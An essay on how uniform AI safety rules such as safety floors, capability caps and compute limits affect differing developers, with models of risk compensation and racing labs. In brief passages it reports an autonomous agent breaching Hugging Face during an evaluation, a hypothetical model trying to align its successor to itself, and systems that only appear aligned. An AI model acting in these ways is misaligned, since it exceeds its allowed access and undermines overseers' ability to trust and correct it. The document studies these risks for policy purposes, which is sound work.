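# How uniform safety rules affect AI developers that differ, and the options they have to offset risk

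## Uniform rules, differing developers and the ways they can offset risk

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Many of the safety rules that governments, researchers and the companies propose are uniform, which means that every developer a rule covers faces the same requirement at the same level. In September 2026, for instance, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop stronger systems, as the economist Li Gan notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The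 strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Suppose a law requires every developer to spend at least 25 percent of its computing power, or compute, on safety research. The figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. A developer that already spends 30 percent could cut its safety share by 5 points and still comply. Another spends 5 percent on safety, 50 percent on research that makes its models more capable and 45 percent on serving customers, which is the split Gan takes as a baseline. It can comply by taking another 20 points from serving customers, which leaves its capability research at full pace, or from capability research, which slows its progress. The law also lets both developers treat the results of their safety research as a reason to release a stronger model sooner. Its effect on danger therefore depends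 heavily on choices it does not regulate, and different developers will make those choices differently.

Uniform rules still have advantages. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on compute applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government cannot easily use it to punish a company it dislikes, whereas case-by-case judgments of risk would leave more room for that. A common rule also eases the worry that a company that slows down alone will lose its lead. Industry, however, prefers flexible rules that leave room for each company's products and business model, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), CSIS's comparison of nine state, international and industry frameworks. That preference may be self-interested and still be reasonable, because the most effective protection for one developer can be useless to another.

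### Five kinds of rule

A *safety floor* is a minimum amount of safety work or a minimum set of safeguards, like the 25 percent share above. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, and it doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart. It therefore proposes making companies publish the code and results from that share of compute. A company that used the share for capability research would then pay for all of that research and hand the benefit to its competitors.

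A *capability cap* limits how capable a system may be or how widely a developer may deploy it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki did not name an initial level.

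A *speed limit* caps how fast a developer may advance capability, but not the level it may eventually reach. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to develop their own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build a more advanced one. A regulator can also slow development by limiting inputs such as compute. The AI Futures Project would combine its 25 percent safety floor with a requirement that 70 percent of compute serve outside customers. That would leave 5 percent for capability research, a tenth of what the second developer above uses for it.

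A *compute limit* caps the computation used to train a model or the computing power a developer holds. The usual unit for training is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Its drafters would have preferred to limit capability directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four compute-limit proposals with numerical thresholds. The thresholds above which they would prohibit training differ by a factor of a thousand, from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP.

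A *risk cap* is a maximum on the estimated probability of serious harm, and the developer chooses how to stay under it. The AI Futures Project gives the example of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as estimated by third-party assessors. The group concedes that this is enormously high. No one has measured these risks, and the group arrived at its figure by guessing that development at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that a risk cap could reduce this to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China.

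The kinds of rule differ in what a regulator has to measure and in what they leave to the developer.

| Kind of rule | What a regulator has to measure | What the developer can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety floor | How the developer divides its compute, or which safeguards it has in place | Capability, speed, breadth of deployment |
| Capability cap | How capable or how widely available a model is | Safeguards, safety spending, speed below the cap |
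| Speed limit | Research compute, waiting times or capability growth | Safeguards, deployment, the level it finally reaches |
| Compute limit | Training computation or chips | Algorithms, data, deployment, safeguards |
| Risk cap | The probability of serious harm | Any mix of capability and safeguards that stays under the cap |

Thresholds that are easier to measure tend to be less directly linked to risk. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability thresholds as more directly linked to risk than compute thresholds, and easier to measure than risk thresholds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) draws a related contrast between two rules for a single lab. A rule that fixes how the lab divides its compute determines when it reaches each level of capability, but the risk still depends on how productive safety research turns out to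 be. A cap on risk limits the danger but lets the length of the delay vary.

### When a rule binds

A rule *binds* a developer if it changes what the developer does, and is *slack* if the developer would have complied anyway. Both definitions hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, because a rule that is slack for one developer can still affect it by slowing down a rival.

The effect of a safety floor depends heavily on its level. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at around 5 percent, which would not constrain either developer in the example above. A 25 percent floor would take a fifth of the second developer's compute away from other uses.

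A rule can also require change from only a few companies in an industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Eleven covered protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against theft. Eight set conditions for halting development if safeguards proved insufficient; the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not. A law requiring all twelve to adopt such conditions would therefore, on paper, have required only these four to change their policies. But companies can rewrite their own policies, so the law would also prevent the other eight from dropping their conditions later.

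### How developers differ

A developer's capability affects when a rule starts to bind it. The AI Futures Project estimates that US developers have a raw lead of about four to eight months over Chinese ones. If both countries capped capability at the level of today's best model, the cap would bind the US leaders at once and the Chinese developers, on that estimate, roughly half a year later. A rule that binds only the leaders can also slow followers it does not cover, because followers learn from leaders, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The group estimates that if US development halted, China would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than the raw lead.

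How developers deploy a model determines which protections they can use. A company that hosts its model runs it on servers it controls, so it can monitor use, block requests and close accounts. A company that releases open weights publishes the parameters for anyone to run, and it cannot take them back. A company can also restrict access to selected customers, or keep its model for internal use, where the model may still write code, run experiments or act on outside systems.

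Two events in 2026 show why these differences matter for regulation. In April, according to CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation of an unreleased OpenAI model. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

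Risk preference is the amount of danger a developer will accept for a given gain. Gan expresses something close to it as the cut in the hazard of catastrophe that a lab demands before it accepts one more month of delay. Real companies do not publish this figure, so outsiders have to infer it from conduct. Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That is some evidence of caution, but a company may delay because it dislikes risk more than its rivals do, because it believes the risk is greater, or because its lead is long enough that it can wait. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage, but adds that at other times it does not.

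Apparent recklessness is just as hard to interpret, because competition alone can produce it, even among developers with the same temperament. The three labs in Gan's racing model are identical, yet each accepts far more danger than they would all choose together, because each gains by finishing first.

### Risk compensation and substitute safeguards

An *offsetting option* is a choice the rule doesn't restrict that can make up for a change in risk. One such option is *risk compensation*, which means using a safer system more dangerously, so that some, all or more than all of the safety gain is lost. Suppose better monitoring cuts a model's chance of a serious accident from 4 percent to 2 percent, and the developer responds by releasing a more capable model. If that raises the chance to 3 percent, half the safety gain is lost. At 4 percent all of it is lost, and at 5 percent an accident is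 more likely than before the monitoring improved. This can happen without carelessness, because better safety lets a developer gain more capability for the same amount of danger, and a company that values capability will often do so.

The other option is a *substitute safeguard*, a protection that a developer uses in place of another or to make up for greater danger elsewhere. The restricted release of Mythos is an example. The model's capability raised the danger, and limiting who could use it brought some of that danger back down. A company might also choose a more expensive design whose reasoning humans can follow, or pay for closer monitoring of the models it runs internally. (Emission-style offset credits are a different thing, since a polluter that buys them pays someone else for a reduction and counts it as its own.)

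Preventing risk compensation can make a safety gain last. In the example, a cap that holds capability where it was keeps the chance of an accident at 2 percent, because the developer cannot respond to the improvement by building a stronger model. Without such a limit, some of the gain may be lost. In Gan's model, when every lab must do more safety research but can still choose its speed, the labs race faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

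A uniform rule can increase risk if it displaces safeguards that work better for a particular developer. Suppose a company hosts its model, has 30 units to spend on safety, and gets most of its protection from monitoring live use. If a rule makes it spend 25 units on pre-release tests that catch little, only 5 remain for monitoring, and the danger may rise even though total safety spending is unchanged. A capability cap also weakens safeguards, because a developer that may not release a stronger model whatever protections it adds loses one commercial reason to build them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, asks that policies on automated AI research avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs. A rule that gives no credit for extra safeguards could put those labs at such a disadvantage.

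The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches its model trying to align the next model to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but the company should withdraw the model until it has good mitigations in place. Unlike a limit on research compute, a risk cap rewards this step, because withdrawing the model lowers the company's estimated risk.

How much safety a rule gives up by not letting developers offset risk in other ways depends on how well safeguards work on very capable systems, and people who take the danger seriously disagree about this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards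 woefully inadequate for a race to superintelligence. On that view, a capability cap gives up little safety, because no available safeguard could offset a large enough increase in capability.

In practice the two options are hard to tell apart. A company that releases a stronger model behind tighter access controls may have added the controls to offset the new danger, or it may have accepted the danger because it had the controls. An outsider sees the same release either way, and safety depends on whether the total risk went up. A risk cap limits that total directly, if assessors can estimate it, but it still allows risk compensation below the cap. The AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that companies could advance capability whenever they had a strong safety case. Under a cap of 1 percent a month, however, a cautious company whose risk is 0.2 percent could increase it fivefold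 without breaking any rule.

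## What a safety floor and a capability cap do to one developer and to three

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Philip Trammell (2024) works out how much risk compensation to expect in the simplest case, with one rational developer, no rivals and no regulator.

### One developer's choice

In Trammell's model, people outside the company first do some amount of safety work, $S$. The developer then chooses $C$, which stands for how capable its AI system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. The system either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. Trammell calls the safe outcome survival, and its probability is

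$$P = e^{-C/S}.$$

Survival is certain when capability $C$ is zero. The probability of survival falls as $C$ rises, but it falls more slowly with more safety work $S$. When $C$ equals $S$, the probability is $e^{-1}$, about 37 percent.

If the system is safe, the developer receives a utility of $C + k$, where utility is a number for how much it values an outcome. Catastrophe has a utility of zero. The constant $k$ is therefore the value the developer places on having no AI at all, relative to catastrophe, and it is positive for anyone who would rather live without AI than die from it. Multiplying the two terms gives the developer's expected utility:

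$$EU = e^{-C/S}(C + k).$$

Trammell measures capability in units of utility, so one unit of $C$ is whatever improvement the developer values at one unit of utility. Adding $C$ directly is therefore not a strong assumption. The restrictive assumption is that $C$ can grow without limit.

To find the developer's best choice, differentiate with respect to $C$:

$$\frac{dEU}{dC} = e^{-C/S}\left(1 - \frac{C+k}{S}\right).$$

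This is positive as long as $C + k$ is less than $S$, so the developer keeps adding capability until $C = S - k$. If $S$ is no larger than $k$, it chooses $C = 0$ and deploys nothing dangerous. Putting $C = S - k$ back into the survival formula gives

$$P = e^{-(1 - k/S)}.$$

If $k$ is zero, the chance of survival is 37 percent however much safety work anyone does. If $k$ is positive, survival becomes less likely as $S$ rises. More safety work raises the chance of survival only if $k$ is negative, which means the developer considers life without AI worse than catastrophe.

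When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, a developer with $k = 1$ raises its capability from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 61 to 47 percent. If capability had stayed at 1, survival would have risen to 78 percent.

This happens because the developer compares proportional changes. Adding capability raises its utility at a proportional rate of $1/(C+k)$ and lowers survival at a proportional rate of $1/S$, and the developer stops where the two are equal. Doubling $S$ halves the proportional loss, so the developer adds capability until $C + k$ has doubled, in this case from 2 to 4. Since $k$ is fixed at 1, $C$ triples from 1 to 3. Survival depends only on the ratio of capability to safety work, so it falls. If $k$ is negative, $C$ less than doubles and survival rises.

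A developer with a positive $k$ also has something to lose, so it deploys little or nothing when safety is poor. Safety work can make it worthwhile for the developer to take a gamble it would otherwise have refused. Trammell compares this to aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

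We can also explain the result by treating capability and survival as two goods that the developer buys. Doubling $S$ lets it have twice the capability at the same survival, which is like a cut in the price of capability. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper may spend the savings on more potatoes or may buy carrots in place of potatoes, depending on how well one replaces the other. At $k = 0$ these two effects cancel out, so survival stays the same. At a higher $k$ the developer is more willing to trade survival for capability, so the second effect is larger and survival falls. Environmental economists know of a similar effect. Gan notes that limits on pollution per unit of output can lead firms to produce more.

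Trammell distinguishes this effect from *crowding out*, in which a developer cuts its own safety work because outsiders are doing more. The developer in his model does no safety work of its own, so it has nothing to cut. A safety floor can stop crowding out, but it does not address $C$.

### Whether lower survival is a loss

The extra safety work leaves the developer in the example better off by its own standards. Its expected utility rises from 1.21 to 1.89, because tripled capability more than makes up for the lower chance of enjoying it. Someone with the same values would welcome the change, but someone who values capability equally and life without AI more might not. The break-even point is a $k$ of about 6, six times the developer's own.

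Whether the extra safety work does harm depends on how far the developer's interests differ from everyone else's, a difference central to *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023). A company will not deploy a badly aligned system, one that often acts against its developer's intentions, because an accident would hurt the company too. A very well aligned system is mostly safe to deploy. They call the range between these a dangerous valley, where the system is safe enough that deploying it benefits the company but not society. They suggest licences, under which a regulator could block a deployment that carries more risk than society will accept. They don't conclude that alignment work is harmful on balance, and they expect governments and funders to be able to manage the problem.

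The size of $k$ also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 after a successful launch. On those numbers, launching immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation is below 97 percent. Life without superintelligence is worth 40 and success is worth 1,400, so $k$ is positive but tiny compared with the value of success. A developer that reasoned this way and chose its capability by Trammell's formula would end up close to the 37 percent case. Counting future generations would increase both values, since humanity may also have a long future without superintelligence.

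### Limits on useful capability, mistaken beliefs and delays

Trammell considers the assumption of unlimited capability unrealistic. Building and deploying ever more capable systems costs money, so even a developer with no safety worries would stop somewhere. Call that level $\bar{C}$. The developer then chooses $S - k$ until it reaches $\bar{C}$ and stays there however safe the system becomes. With $k = 1$ and an upper limit of 3, survival first falls and then recovers:

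| Safety work $S$ | Capability $C$ | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 3 | 61% |
| 12 | 3 | 78% |

Once the developer reaches the capability limit, it can't respond to safety improvements by adding capability, so the full benefit of each improvement goes to raising the odds of survival. Trammell thinks aviation went through both phases. Early safety improvements persuaded people to start flying, and later ones made each flight much safer, because flying more recklessly would have gained passengers little beyond a few minutes and a slightly cheaper ticket.

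The distance from the limit therefore matters more than the current level of danger. Trammell imagines heroin being made exactly as safe as alcohol. Heroin now causes fewer deaths than alcohol, largely because its danger deters most people. The safer version might eventually attract more users than alcohol and so kill more people.

He doubts that the switch from full compensation to none would be as abrupt as in the table. Making planes 1 percent safer might make pilots slightly more careless, but not 1 percent more. As a developer nears its limit, it gains less and less from extra capability, so safety still holds it back a little and some compensation remains.

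*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar dependence on limits in a model with a social planner in place of a company. The result depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When it is above one, utility in the model has an upper limit, and the planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI would speed up growth. When it is one or below, utility has no upper limit, and the planner tolerates far more risk, increasingly so as growth gets faster.

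Developers may also be wrong about the danger. Suppose a developer believes its system is as safe as it would be if $S$ were twice its true value. It then chooses $C = 2S - k$, which is more dangerous at every level of safety work than the choice it would make without the error. With $k = 1$ and $S = 2$, survival is 22 percent, compared with 61 percent without the error. Doubling $S$ then lowers survival to 17 percent. A constant error of this kind reduces survival but doesn't change whether more safety work raises or lowers it.

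Overestimating what additional safety work achieves is more damaging. If the developer thinks danger falls with the square of $S$ when it really falls in proportion to $S$, the same doubling cuts survival from 22 percent to about 2. Guest and colleagues describe several ways such a false belief could arise: a system may only appear aligned, a technique that works on current systems may fail on stronger ones, or a company may do work chiefly to look safe. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits for this reason, and they want developers to keep the ability to restrict or withdraw a model they have misjudged. By Trammell's logic, tests that reveal danger have an advantage over work that reduces it, because they give the developer a reason to go faster only if the results are better than it expected.

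Compensation also takes time. In the example where safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the chance of survival is 78 percent until the developer has built and deployed a more capable system. A long delay helps a lot if it covers a dangerous period, and Trammell suggests favouring safety work in areas where developers will be slow to respond. The delay also makes compensation hard to detect, because a researcher who sees no faster deployment in the month after publishing a safety paper has learned little about what will happen over several years.

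### Whether developers hold back enough for this to matter

A commenter on Trammell's post objected that the effect requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers are giving up a lot they could achieve if they weren't worried about safety. The commenter saw no such restraint at the time and thought there might never be any. If developers go at full speed whatever the danger, safety work cannot make them go faster, so it simply reduces risk.

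Trammell largely accepted the point about the present. He had no firm view on how large the effect is for AI, and he agreed that safety concerns were not holding capability far below its limit, because even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. He expected this to change if developers could build systems that would bring enormous benefits if deployed successfully but carried a large risk of disaster. A developer might then hold back a lot of capability, and would release some of it with each safety improvement.

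That exchange took place in 2024. Since then, Anthropic has restricted its release of Mythos and later delayed pretraining. Both are signs of restraint, though neither shows how far the company would go if the danger disappeared. They make the claim that developers never hold back harder to defend, so Trammell's concern is now more relevant.

The commenter also argued that safety research can give developers a similar picture of the risks, as well as make systems safer. When most developers hold back, the one that expects the least danger is the most likely to press ahead. Research that shows everyone similar risks can restrain that developer, even if a pure improvement in safety would lead the others to take more risk. Trammell welcomed this point and replied that concern about risk compensation could then be a reason to keep safety research focused on informing developers about the risks.

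### Three developers under the same rules

A uniform rule applies to developers with different values of $S$ and $k$. This example has three, called A, B and D because C already stands for capability. The figures are illustrative calculations using Trammell's formula. They don't come from a published study or describe a real company.

- A has $S = 2$ and $k = 1$.
- B has $S = 4$ and $k = 1$, so it has the same values as A and twice the safety work.
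- D has $S = 2$ and $k = -1$.

D is an extreme case because its leaders would prefer catastrophe to a world without AI. A negative $k$ is easier to imagine for lesser disasters. For example, a startup that will go bankrupt unless it deploys might consider bankruptcy worse than a serious accident.

A catastrophe from any one developer ends everything, and the three risks are independent, so the probability of joint survival is the product of the three survival probabilities. The risk each developer creates lowers the others' expected utility by the same proportion whatever they choose, so it does not affect their choices. The example leaves out competition between developers, which can change those choices a great deal. The safety floor requires $S$ to be at least 4, and the capability cap requires $C$ to be at most 2.

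| Rule | A | B | D | Joint survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $C = 1$, 61% | $C = 3$, 47% | $C = 3$, 22% | 6.4% |
| Safety floor, $S \geq 4$ | $C = 3$, 47% | $C = 3$, 47% | $C = 5$, 29% | 6.4% |
| Capability cap, $C \leq 2$ | $C = 1$, 61% | $C = 2$, 61% | $C = 2$, 37% | 13.5% |
| Both | $C = 2$, 61% | $C = 2$, 61% | $C = 2$, 61% | 22.3% |

The safety floor binds A and D and is slack for B. Both A and D double their safety work, but joint survival doesn't change. A triples its capability and becomes more dangerous, while D raises its capability only from 3 to 5 and becomes safer. The two changes cancel exactly because A's $k$ and D's are equal and opposite. If D's $k$ were 0, its survival would stay at 37 percent, A's would still fall, and the floor would reduce joint survival from 10.5 to 8.2 percent. If D's $k$ were $-2$, the floor would increase joint survival from 3.9 to 5.0 percent.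 A regulator would have to know how each company values life without AI to predict even whether the floor would raise or lower joint survival.

Setting the floor higher doesn't improve joint survival, which stays at 6.4 percent for any floor between 2 and 4 and is 5.6 percent at 8. As the floor rises without limit, joint survival approaches 5.0 percent, because each developer's own chance of survival approaches 37 percent.

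The cap does better without any additional safety work. It binds B and D, which would both have chosen a capability of 3. A wants only 1, so the cap doesn't constrain A or change its survival.

A and B have the same values, and the cap restrains B alone only because B has done more safety work, which made a higher level of capability worth its risk. At the cap, B has twice A's capability and the same survival, 61 percent. If A went up to the cap with its current safety work, its survival would be 37 percent. A uniform cap allows this but forbids B, which has better safeguards, to take the smaller risk of going to a capability of 3, where B's survival would be 47 percent.

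The example also shows how much the cap would weaken B's incentive to do safety work if developers had to pay for that work themselves, which they don't in Trammell's model. A small increase in $S$ is worth about 0.35 units of utility to B per unit of safety work without the cap, and about 0.23 with it. B loses more than a third of its incentive, but keeps the rest because it still wants to survive.

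Combining the two rules gives the best result of the four, but it raises D's survival and not A's. D was already at the cap, so it cannot respond to the floor by raising capability, and the extra safety work lifts its survival from 37 to 61 percent. A was below the cap. The floor leads it to want a capability of 3, and the cap stops it at 2. That increase in capability cancels A's entire safety gain and leaves its survival at 61 percent, the same as with no rule. A cap ends risk compensation only where it binds, so a developer that starts below it has room to compensate. With the cap at 1, A would have stayed where it was, and the floor would have raised its survival to 78 percent.

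Doubling the safety floor from 4 to 8 lowers joint survival without a capability cap, but with the cap at 2 it raises joint survival from 22.3 to 47.2 percent. Trammell suggests this kind of combination, a policy that increases $S$ and limits $C$.

The gain lasts only while the cap stays in place. If a regulator responds to the floor of 8 by raising the cap from 2 to 4, joint survival returns to 22.3 percent. Pachocki's milestone-based limits are designed to loosen in this way. That may be sensible, because the benefits of capability count too. But it means that whoever sets the limit, rather than the company, decides how much of the safety gain to trade for capability, and Guest and colleagues point out that regulators can enter the dangerous valley as well.

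Two simplifications in the example make the floor look worse than it may be. The example treats safety work as free, whereas a real floor may slow a developer by taking compute from capability research. It also assumes that the developers' risks are independent. If the risks were instead perfectly correlated, for example because all three companies rely on one alignment technique, anything that defeated a safer company's safeguards would also defeat a more dangerous company's. The chance of joint survival would then equal the most dangerous developer's chance of survival, which is 22 percent without rules, 29 percent with the floor, 37 percent with the cap and 61 percent with both. The ranking of cap, floor and both stays the same, but the floor now helps because only D's improvement matters.

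### Which results depend on the formula

The exact percentages and the floor's failure in the three-developer example both follow from the exponential form of $P$. Another commenter argued that some useful AI poses no threat of catastrophe, so the probability of survival should stay flat at first as capability rises. Trammell replied with the formula $P = 1 - C^2/S$, which is nearly flat at low capability. With $k = 0$, the developer chooses $C = \sqrt{S/3}$ and survival is two thirds whatever $S$ is, so safety work again has no effect on it, and with $k = 1$ safety work still backfires.

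With this formula, the floor affects the three developers' joint survival differently. Raising $S$ to 4 lowers A's survival from 85 to 81 percent and raises D's from 26 to 41 percent, so joint survival rises from 18 to 27 percent. Each developer's survival moves in the same direction as before, but D's gain is now much larger than A's loss.

Trammell's results hold only partly for $P = S/(C+S)$, though he writes that they hold for this formula also. With this formula and unlimited capability, expected utility always rises with $C$ when $S$ is greater than $k$ and always falls with $C$ when $S$ is smaller. The developer therefore jumps from no capability to as much as it can get once $S$ passes $k$. Safety work lowers survival at the jump, but the developer never chooses a level in between, so $C = S - k$ no longer describes its choice. If capability has an upper limit, all safety work after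 the jump raises survival.

In all these formulas, more safety work lets a developer multiply its capability by some factor while keeping survival the same. Gan's model of a single lab makes a similar assumption. A fixed addition to safety knowledge halves the hazard at any given capability and pace, which has the same effect as doubling $S$ in Trammell's formula. But Gan's lab has to follow a prescribed path. Under one policy, it devotes all its compute to safety research for a time and then carries out the development it would have done at full speed. It reaches the same final capability later, and the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75. That result assumes that safety research is at least as productive as a minimum the regulator relies on, and the scenario is built on the AI Futures Project's guesses. Safety research lowers the risk so much in this model partly because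 the rule prevents the lab from using it to build more capable systems.

Safety work can reduce the risk at some levels of capability without reducing it at others. Suppose a new safeguard protects systems up to $C = 1$ and does nothing for stronger ones. Even with no cap in force, A would stay at 1, because going further would mean losing the protection, and its chance of survival would rise from 61 to 78 percent. Trammell recommends looking for safety work that makes the system a developer was already going to deploy much safer without doing the same for one it had ruled out. A safety floor could aim for the same effect by requiring safeguards specific to current systems, but stronger systems will eventually need protection too.

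The benefit of combining a binding cap with a floor depends less on the formula. Once the cap fixes $C$, more safety work raises survival under any of the smooth formulas here, by the definition of $S$. However, the claim that B reaches the cap because of its safety work holds only if that work makes higher capability more attractive, which the safeguard limited to $C = 1$ would not do.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a sharper relationship between safety and capability, in which a developer's AI is safe if and only if its capability lies within a "safety range" that safety research extends. A developer that knew its range exactly would use every safety gain to increase capability, stop at the edge, and be in no danger, so complete compensation would be harmless. In practice nobody knows exactly where the edge is, and the paper relies on risk evaluation to track it. A cap is therefore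 useful as a margin for error.

The catastrophe Trammell considers is equally bad at every level of capability, and only its probability changes. *AI Safety* (2024) varies the severity instead. It compares AI safety measures to chalk that helps a climber get higher before an inevitable fall. If the fall is certain and a higher one is worse, the chalk harms even a careful climber. The argument is valid, but it depends on the very strong premise that the fall is certain. If safety work can prevent failure altogether, the conclusion no longer follows. A capability cap also addresses the danger of a worse failure, because it limits how capable the AI can be when it fails.

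The results can also change if the developer chooses a date instead of a level of capability. In *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, one actor decides when to deploy a system whose danger falls over time. If that danger falls by 10 percent a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, the best policy is to wait until deployment carries a risk of about 1 percent. Faster safety progress lowers the acceptable risk because each year of waiting achieves more, so better safety research leads to a safer launch here. Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, because the danger soon becomes small in the first case and waiting gains little in the second. Delays are longest at rates in between, so a safety floor that speeds up research could lengthen one developer's delay and shorten another's.

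## Safety floors and speed limits when developers race

The developer in Trammell's model has no rivals, so it only has to weigh capability against its own survival. In Gan's racing model of November 2026, three identical labs compete to finish first, and a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the value of all three. Because the labs are identical, the model is useful for studying how a uniform rule affects a race, but not how the rule treats developers that differ.

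### How the racing model works

The race takes place during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a share $x$ of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and the rest into serving customers. It chooses $x$ once and keeps to it. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. A lab that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore finishes after 22 months instead of 18.

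The danger at any moment is a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is capability, $\dot{F}$ is how fast it is rising, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which accumulates over time. The term $k(F)\dot{F}$ is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. A lab that slows down will know more when it reaches each level, but it will also spend longer there. Integrating $\lambda$ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

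The model's inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and the number of companies come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, then calculates how strong competition must be for them to choose that share. The model is therefore useful for comparing rules within one scenario, but it is not evidence of how fast real labs race or how dangerous that is.

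### When a lab stops slowing down

The *value of a month*, $V$, is the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes when every lab delays. It is given by $V(x) = H'(x)/\tau(x)$, where $H'(x)$ is the hazard that a small increase in the research share $x$ adds and $\tau(x)$ the number of months it saves. Over the relevant range, $V$ is higher when the labs are going faster. A lab that is slowing down therefore gets less safety from each further month, and it stops when $V$ falls to what Gan calls its hurdle, the smallest reduction in hazard for which it would still accept the delay.

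Take a lab in a race with $N-1$ identical rivals. If it alone delays by a month, the industry's hazard falls by only $V/N$, because its system accounts for one $N$th of the total. In return it gives up $r$, the monthly discount rate, because its payoff comes later. It also becomes less likely to win a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$, and the prize makes up a share $\pi$ of everything the industry stands to gain. For a lab that is level with its rivals, the lost odds cost $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$. The lab accepts the delay if $V/N$ is at least as large as the two costs together, which means

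$$V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Under a common rule, all the labs delay together. The hazard falls by the whole of $V$ and nobody loses ground, so the condition is only

$$V \geq r.$$

With three labs, $r = 0.25$ percent, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the racing hurdle is 8.3 percent a month and the common-rule hurdle is 0.25 percent. A racing lab demands 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the three labs would if they decided together. This gap doesn't require extreme competition, since a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize with probability 55 percent, compared with a third when all three are level.

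Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. This is weak evidence about real labs because Gan chose $\kappa$ to fill exactly this gap. But the calculation does show that impatience and disregard for the danger to others could not alone explain a race this fast in this scenario. The labs devote 50 percent of compute to capability research only if they both compete for the prize and disregard some of the danger to others. If the prize no longer depends on speed, they cut capability research to 0.33 percent and the risk drops to 12 percent. If they still compete for the prize but each counts the full hazard its own research adds, they choose 3.1 percent and the risk is 33 percent.

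The result also depends on how dangerous full speed is. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the racing hurdle is 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common-rule hurdle. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, 50 percent is not an equilibrium (a choice no lab would want to abandon alone), however strong the competition is.

### What a safety floor does to the race

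Suppose a regulator makes every lab spend 25 percent of its compute on safety research instead of 5 percent. In Gan's model of a race, the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, which leaves none for serving customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. With a floor of 10 percent, capability research rises to 58.9 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls to 67.5 percent.

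The labs speed up because better safety leaves less danger for a delay to remove. The value of a month's delay drops below the hurdle, so the labs go faster until that value rises back to the hurdle or they run out of compute.

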